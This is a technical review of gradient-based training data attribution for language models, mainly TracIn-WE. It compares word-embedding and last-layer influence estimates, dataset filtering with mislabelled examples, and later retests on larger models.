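The small standard deviations understate the uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping (resampling the retraining results), so they mainly capture the randomness of retraining, not the variation from using different test comments or a different original model. Between the two versions of the paper, TracIn-WE's AUC-DEL− on Toxicity went from 0.122 to 0.149 and TracIn-Last's from 0.007 to 0.023. Both changes are several times the listed standard deviation. The order of the methods stayed the same, but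 a ratio such as "six times better" depends heavily on the exact value of a denominator so close to zero.

### Influence without shared words

TracIn-WE adds up contributions from shared words, so it might miss training examples that make the same point in other words. Yeh and colleagues tested this on Toxicity by removing only training comments that shared almost no words with the test comment. They also froze the word embeddings, so training changed only the layers above them.

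They froze the embeddings because training might otherwise separate two words that start with the same embedding. An example containing only the first word could move its vector away from the second's, and what the network learned might not carry over. With frozen embeddings, the network treats the two words identically, so whatever it learns about one applies to the other.

| Method | AUC-DEL+, frozen | AUC-DEL−, frozen | AUC-DEL+, trained | AUC-DEL−, trained |
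|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-Last | −0.006 | 0.010 | 0.001 | −0.013 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.018 | 0.026 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| TracIn-WE-Topk | −0.016 | 0.026 | 0.003 | −0.007 |
| TracIn-WE without start and end tokens | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.006 | −0.004 |
| Start and end tokens only | −0.008 | 0.015 | not reported | not reported |

With frozen embeddings, TracIn-WE did best, though its effects were less than a fifth of those in the unrestricted test. Without the start and end tokens, it stopped working, which confirms that these tokens carry influence between differently worded comments. TracIn-WE did better with the tokens and the few remaining shared words together than with the tokens alone, so the tokens don't account for the whole score.

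When the embeddings were trained, every method failed. Removing proponents made the correct class very slightly more likely and removing opponents made it less likely, the reverse of what should happen. Yeh and colleagues concluded that no method could find influential examples without word overlap in this setting. They suspected that such examples hardly influence each other unless the embeddings are frozen, but the data can't rule out that the influence exists and all the methods miss it. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because ordinary fine-tuning trains the embeddings, and the test offers no evidence that TracIn-WE can link texts with different wording in that case.

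The frozen test also casts some doubt on the cancellation argument. A frozen layer doesn't move, so the denominator of its cancellation ratio is zero and the ratio is infinite, as it is for the unused bias in the linear model. By that argument TracIn should ignore the layer, yet the layer's gradients gave the best scores in the test. TracIn-WE also can't have been measuring how updates to the embeddings changed the test loss, because the embeddings weren't updated. It must have worked as a measure of similarity between examples, which is closer to the explanation that Yeh and colleagues had moved to an appendix. The effects are small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

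### Repairing mistakes

Yeh and colleagues also used the method to correct particular errors, the task that had motivated it. They picked 40 Toxicity comments that the model misclassified with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. For each comment, they either removed the strongest opponents or replaced the most harmful word in each opponent with a padding token, then retrained the model ten times. They compared the method with last-layer influence functions, which can't be broken down by word, so for those they chose the words to replace by the size of each word's gradient.

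| Change to the training data | Fixed with TracIn-WE-Topk | Fixed with last-layer influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| None (retraining only) | 30% | 30% |
| Remove the top 50 opponents | 73% | 33% |
| Blank one word in each of the top 200 opponents | 70% | 30% |

Retraining alone fixed nearly a third of the mistakes (first row). Last-layer influence functions added almost nothing to that, while TracIn-WE-Topk fixed about 40 percentage points more. Overall accuracy fell by 0.01% after removing 50 examples and by less than 0.02% after blanking the words. Blanking words is the more attractive repair because it keeps nearly all of the text in the training set, although it required changing four times as many comments.

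All 40 mistakes were borderline. A small change is enough to correct a prediction at 0.45, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method could correct a mistake that the model makes with 95% confidence.

Repairing a prediction can also make the model worse if the test example is mislabelled. One test comment in the paper is a mock-official message advising a Wikipedia user to kill himself, which the dataset labels non-toxic. TracIn-WE's strongest opponent for it is a training comment with much the same message, correctly labelled toxic. The influence estimate is sensible, but deleting the opponent would push the model towards the wrong answer. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that someone could use the method to adjust training data and make a model more biased.

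### Finding groups of mislabeled news items

The AG News examples show the same connection between opponents and bad labels. For a test item about an Olympic shooting medal, TracIn-Last's top two proponents are about the football manager Arsène Wenger and the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. They share the test item's label but little else. TracIn-WE's top two are both about the Athens Olympics. Its strongest opponent, a report on Kelly Holmes's Olympic gold in the 800 metres, is labelled World instead of Sports in the dataset.

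Yeh and colleagues used TracIn-WE to group such items into clusters and described each cluster by the words that contributed most often to the scores between its members. One cluster contains reports on golf's Ryder Cup labeled World, and another has reports on Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft labeled Tech/Science, though Business would fit better. Two more consist of almost identical boilerplate text with inconsistent labels. A person could correct a whole cluster with one rule, which is far quicker than checking each item.

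The paper shows five clusters picked as clear cases. It doesn't report how many clusters contained no errors or compare them with clusters based on shared words alone, so it is hard to say how useful the clustering would be for cleaning a dataset. "Ryder" and "PeopleSoft" are the sort of rare words that TF-IDF would pick up.

### What the experiments left untested

All the experiments were on classification. Yeh and colleagues left text generation to later work and cautioned that the last layer of a generative model may discard less information. A toxicity classifier has to reduce a comment to two scores, but a model that predicts the next word has to keep enough detail to choose among thousands of words. The case against using the last layer to estimate influence could therefore be much weaker for chatbots than for toxicity classifiers.

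The experiments used only 30 test examples for MNLI and 40 for Toxicity because each one required hundreds of retraining runs. That is enough to establish a sixfold difference, but not to rank methods with similar scores or to find the kinds of text on which TracIn-WE fails.

The largest gap concerns the middle layers, since "First is better than last" compares the two ends of the network. In a supplementary test on Toxicity, the second layer scored −0.031 and 0.017, slightly better than the last layer's −0.025 and 0.007 in the same version of the results and far behind TracIn-WE's −0.105 and 0.122. But one layer of a very small model is weak evidence. BERT-base has twelve transformer layers, and the 2022 experiments did not include any of the middle ones. Vitel and Chhabra later found that middle layers often did better on larger models.

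## Later attribution methods and the retest on larger models

### Tracing facts in a generative model

Yeh and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the embedding layer also did well in a study of a text-generating model published later in 2022. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, tried to find the training sentences that had taught a model a particular fact. (Frederick Liu worked on both papers, so the two results aren't fully independent.)

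They fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model that fills in missing words, on about 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia abstracts. For the main comparison, they chose facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. A good method should rank the sentences that state the fact above all others. They used a version of TracIn that divides each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so that training examples with large gradients don't dominate:

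$$\text{TracIn-cosine}(x, x') = \sum_c \frac{\nabla \ell(x, \Theta_c) \cdot \nabla \ell(x', \Theta_c)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(x, \Theta_c) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(x', \Theta_c) \rVert}.$$

TracIn worked best with the embedding layer alone, out of the layers and combinations tested. It still scored lower than BM25, a word-matching formula from search engines that makes no use of the model. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, scaled so that 100 means a correct sentence always came first.

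| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| TracIn, pre-training checkpoints | 62.4 | not reported |
| Similarity of internal representations | 64.3 | 99.6 |

The comparison favored TracIn, which only had to rank a shortlist containing every correct sentence and about 300 others. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that mT5 had already partly learned many of the real facts from Wikipedia during pre-training, so fine-tuning produced little gradient to trace. They therefore invented 5,000 entities with four names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and reworded the relations between them. TracIn beat BM25 on these facts. It seems able to trace a fact that the model learned from the candidate sentences, but for real facts a developer would have done better with a search engine.

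### When one matrix serves as both input and output

mT5 has one table for reading words and another for predicting them. Many generative models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, use a single matrix for both. This saves memory, but it breaks the shortcut that makes TracIn-WE cheap.

Row w of the shared matrix is the embedding of word w. The model also multiplies that row by the final activations a_t at each position t to get the score for w as the next word. With cross-entropy loss summed over positions, the gradient on row w is

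$$g_w(x) + o_w(x), \qquad o_w(x) = \sum_t \big( p_{t,w} - \mathbb{1}[y_t = w] \big)\, a_t.$$

The first term is the input gradient that TracIn-WE uses, which is zero unless w occurs in the text. In the second, p_{t,w} is the predicted probability of w at position t, and the indicator is 1 if w is the correct next word. Every word in the vocabulary gets some probability, however small, so in practice every row gets a gradient from every text. Multiplying the gradients of two texts gives

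$$\sum_w g_w(x) \cdot g_w(x') + \sum_w o_w(x) \cdot o_w(x') + \sum_w \big( g_w(x) \cdot o_w(x') + o_w(x) \cdot g_w(x') \big).$$

Only the first sum reduces to the words that both texts share. The second sum is TracIn-Last for an output layer with one class per vocabulary word, so the score now includes the quantity that TracIn-WE was meant to replace. Storage also becomes a problem because Llama 3.2 1B's matrix has about 263 million entries, so storing its gradient at four bytes per entry takes roughly a gigabyte for each training text.

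Recording only the input gradient restores the shortcut, but the result is no longer TracIn for the shared matrix, because a training step changes both how the model reads a word and how it predicts that word. The problem didn't arise in the 2022 experiments because a BERT classifier has a separate classification head instead of the word-prediction layer.

### The 2025 retest

Vitel and Chhabra released their retest in November 2025, for the ICLR 2026 conference. It used four models: RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. The data came from eight tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. For each task and model, the procedure was:

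1. Take up to 4,500 training examples, 500 validation examples and 500 test examples, and flip 20% of the training labels.
2. Fine-tune the model for ten epochs using LoRA, which trains small added matrices in the attention layers and leaves the original weights alone. The word embeddings stay frozen.
3. Estimate the influence of every training example on every validation example at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Do this separately for the word embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers and the classification head.
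4. Average the scores over the validation examples, remove the 30% of training examples that score lowest, retrain, and record the best test accuracy.

The retest ran every experiment with ten random seeds. Besides TracIn, it covered TracIn's cosine version and DataInf, an approximation to influence functions that needs less compute. DataInf still needed too much compute to run on the embeddings.

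The scores for the attention layers come from the LoRA matrices. The retest therefore compares a large, frozen embedding table with small sets of weights that training updated.

### Cancellation as a predictor

Vitel and Chhabra's results support one observation from 2022, that the embeddings have the least cancellation. The embeddings' average ratio was between 2.2 and 3.5 in the three models for which they report it, while the other layer groups ranged from 3.1 to 20.5. (For the frozen embeddings, the denominator has to be the movement that the gradients would have caused.) Most individual embedding weights had almost no cancellation, but for some the ratio was infinite.

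If cancellation made influence estimates worse, a higher cancellation ratio should go with lower accuracy after filtering. Within each layer group, the two had a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3. For TracIn with averaged scores, the correlation was 0.0 on RoBERTa, 0.1 on Llama and 0.0 on Mistral, and none of these was statistically significant.

Comparing the layers of one model tests the 2022 claim more directly, and the results on Llama are nearly the reverse of what the claim predicts. The win rate below is how often filtering with one layer's scores gave better accuracy than filtering with another's, on the same task and seed.

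| Llama 3.2 1B | Cancellation ratio | TracIn win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 2.9 | 0.44 |
| Attention layers 0–3 | 8.4 | 0.54 |
| Attention layers 4–7 | 5.8 | 0.54 |
| Attention layers 8–11 | 4.4 | 0.38 |
| Attention layers 12–15 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Classification head | 3.1 | 0.17 |

The head had barely more cancellation than the embeddings but did far worse, and the attention layers with the most cancellation did best. On RoBERTa and Mistral, the cancellation ratio hardly varied outside the embeddings, while the win rates fell steeply towards the output. Cancellation therefore doesn't appear to explain why the late layers work poorly for averaged TracIn.

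Vitel and Chhabra also present a theorem about a mislabelled training example, a clean one, and two parameters θ and ω, where ω has extreme cancellation. According to the theorem, for at least one validation example, the gap between the two training examples' TracIn scores is larger with both parameters than with θ alone.

For instance, if the mislabelled example has gradients of −1 on θ and −2 on ω, and the clean example has gradients of 2 on both, the cancellation ratio is 3 for θ and infinite for ω.

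| Validation gradient on (θ, ω) | Scores with θ only (mislabelled, clean) | Scores with both (mislabelled, clean) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1, 2 | −3, 4 |
| (1, −1) | −1, 2 | 1, 0 |

In the first row, adding ω widens the gap from 3 to 7. In the second row, it narrows the gap to 1 and ranks the mislabelled example first.

The proof needs at least one validation example of the first kind. It rules out the alternative with a plausible assumption about the data, that the two parameters "typically" have gradients in the same direction on some validation examples. The theorem also measures only the size of the gap, so a wider gap with the mislabelled example on top would count as an improvement. Vitel and Chhabra note that the opposite case also occurs and that the effect depends on the validation example. The theorem is best read as a counterexample to the rule that weights with high cancellation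 always do harm. It doesn't show how often they help, and the experimental results are much stronger evidence.

### Which layers did best

The next table gives each layer's rank under TracIn with averaged scores, followed by its win rate. Layers can share a rank.

| Weights used | RoBERTa-Large | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-WE-Topk | 1 (0.49) | 1 (0.56) | 2 (0.49) | 1 (0.58) |
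| TracIn-WE | 2 (0.48) | 2 (0.52) | 1 (0.51) | 2 (0.50) |
| Whole embedding table | 1 (0.54) | 3 (0.44) | 3 (0.40) | 2 (0.50) |
| Attention, first quarter | 3 (0.50) | 2 (0.54) | 2 (0.42) | 1 (0.61) |
| Attention, second quarter | 5 (0.40) | 1 (0.54) | 1 (0.57) | 2 (0.48) |
| Attention, third quarter | 4 (0.44) | 4 (0.38) | 2 (0.48) | 3 (0.29) |
| Attention, last quarter | 6 (0.36) | 5 (0.22) | 4 (0.30) | 4 (0.20) |
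| Classification head | 7 (0.17) | 6 (0.17) | 5 (0.22) | 4 (0.20) |

A version of the embedding method ranks first on all four models, and the head ranks last or ties for last on all four. For TracIn, then, the 2022 advice to prefer the first layer to the last also holds on the larger models, although the paper's title, *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, suggests otherwise. Early attention layers did about as well as the embeddings, so the embeddings are not the only good choice.

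Small differences in this table mean little. TracIn-WE and TracIn on the whole embedding matrix should give identical scores, because the rows for words that the two examples don't share contribute zero. But their win rates on Qwen are 0.51 and 0.40. The cause may be an implementation detail, such as the handling of padding or the 16-bit arithmetic.

The ranks on Llama are the weakest evidence, because no method with averaged scores beat removing 30% of the training examples at random. On Mistral, averaged scores from the head did worse than random removal on six of the eight tasks.

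The embeddings did less well with the other influence methods. DataInf worked best on the last quarter of RoBERTa's attention layers and on the second quarter of Llama's and Mistral's. With cosine scores, the embeddings tied for first on Mistral but came last or nearly last on Qwen, where the middle two quarters did best. In slides for the ICLR conference, Vitel and Chhabra concluded that middle attention layers work better than both the embeddings and the head. This is a fair summary of the DataInf results and, for the most part, the cosine results, but it is too strong for TracIn, the method that Yeh and colleagues had set out to improve.

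Vitel and Chhabra also ran a smaller test on generative data, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a version of Mistral 7B. The training data were grammar and maths instructions in several categories, and methods were judged on whether they gave the highest scores to training examples from the test example's own category. Early layers did consistently worse, and the last attention layers usually did too. Performance generally peaked around layers 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. This is the clearest evidence against using early layers for generative models. But the test measured only whether categories matched, and a training example from another category can still be influential.

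### Averaging and voting

The head's poor results turned out to depend on averaging scores across validation examples. Suppose a mislabelled training example has scores of −1, −1 and +50 for three validation examples. The average is +16, so the example stays in the training set even though two of its three scores are negative. TracIn-Last is prone to such extreme scores because its loss terms are large for validation examples that the model gets badly wrong.

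Vitel and Chhabra replaced the average with a vote. Each validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. The method counts votes only from validation examples that the model classified correctly, then selects the training examples with the most votes for removal.

On Mistral, voting moved TracIn on the head from 12th place to a tie for first among all combinations of method, layer and aggregation. Accuracy after filtering rose from 71.0% to 83.8% on QNLI, a question-answering task, and from 74.1% to 90.3% on SST-2, a sentiment task. With voting, the head beat TracIn-WE on five of the eight tasks. Excluding misclassified validation examples can't explain most of the improvement, because a simpler method that also excludes them but sums the ranks helped the head little on QNLI and SST-2.

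So the head's gradients contain plenty of information about which labels are wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the last layer has discarded too much. However, voting only helps when there are many scores to combine. For one test example and one set of weights, it leaves the order of the k lowest-scoring training examples unchanged. It therefore couldn't have improved TracIn-Last's results in the 2022 deletion tests, which ranked the training data for one test example at a time.

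### Filtering a dataset and explaining a prediction

The two papers measured different things.

| | Case deletion on Toxicity, 2022 | Filtering, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on | one test example | 500 validation examples |
| Training examples removed | 10 to 100 of 50,000 | 1,350 of 4,500 |
| Outcome | probability of the correct class | accuracy on the test set |

A flipped label tends to do harm across the whole task, so a filter can do well by picking out training examples that look wrong, without knowing which predictions they affect. Case deletion requires a method to find the few examples that matter for one prediction, and a list of generally bad labels would help much less with that.

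*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) provides some evidence that bad labels can be found without estimating influence. In tests on mislabelled data and on data with planted backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's output), gradient attribution did no better than the similarity of internal representations or the size of each training example's gradient, which doesn't depend on the test example.

The retest is therefore good evidence about which layers to use for cleaning a dataset. It is weaker evidence about which layers best explain a single prediction. It doesn't overturn the 2022 deletion results or show how middle layers would have done in those tests.

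### Choosing parameters in 2025 and 2026

Picking one layer amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and every other layer a weight of 0. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn the weights instead. With the parameters split into groups j, and g_j for the gradient on group j, their version of TracIn is

$$\sum_j w_j \, g_j(x) \cdot g_j(x'), \qquad w_j \geq 0.$$

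The true influences aren't labelled, so the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the top k scores stand out from the rest. For GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter text generator, Li and colleagues compared the estimates with the behaviour of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The learned weights raised TracIn's correlation from 6.3% to 9.2%. TRAK, a method that also corrects for correlations between training gradients, reached 12.7% without learned weights. Choosing the parameters well helps, but on this model it didn't make up for TracIn's lack of such a correction. The weights are also fitted to the same ranking they are supposed to improve, so they can reproduce its errors.

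Normalising the gradients can matter as much as the choice of layer. When Akyürek and colleagues used the plain dot product instead, TracIn's score on real facts fell by 33 points with pre-training checkpoints, but by only 3 points with fine-tuning checkpoints, which was within the margin of error.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a problem in the loss itself. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, each stated in up to 50 documents, and checked whether attribution methods could find those documents. TracIn never recovered more than about a third of them, while BM25 did well throughout. Splitting the scores by layer and by token (a word or word piece) showed that a few tokens carried the relevant evidence, and the rest of the document drowned it out. Cross-entropy loss made this worse. If the model gives a token probability p,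 then

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla \ell_{\text{log-odds}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

When a model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the token's loss gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if the token states the fact in question. In one test with a plain gradient dot product, recall was 0.01. Keeping each document's top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. TracIn-WE-Topk also keeps ten positions per text, mainly to save space, so it may have avoided part of this problem by accident, but Yu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

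Methods that use different kinds of information also disagree about which training examples matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Rankings based on gradients, internal representations and word overlap agreed poorly, and the level of agreement depended on the task. A word-matching method that takes little compute therefore can't simply replace TracIn, though the comparison doesn't show which ranking is right.

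Attribution scores computed without the word embeddings can still reflect a text's format rather than its meaning. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or a choice of four letters. They compared gradients without the input and output word tables, so that shared vocabulary couldn't raise the similarity. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. Gradients from the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero. The pattern held in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

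Kim and colleagues found the same bias in training data that other researchers had selected with a cosine version of TracIn. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool. These scores could still be accurate estimates of influence, because practice with a format can lower the loss on a test in that format. But a developer who takes a high score as a sign of related subject matter will often be wrong.
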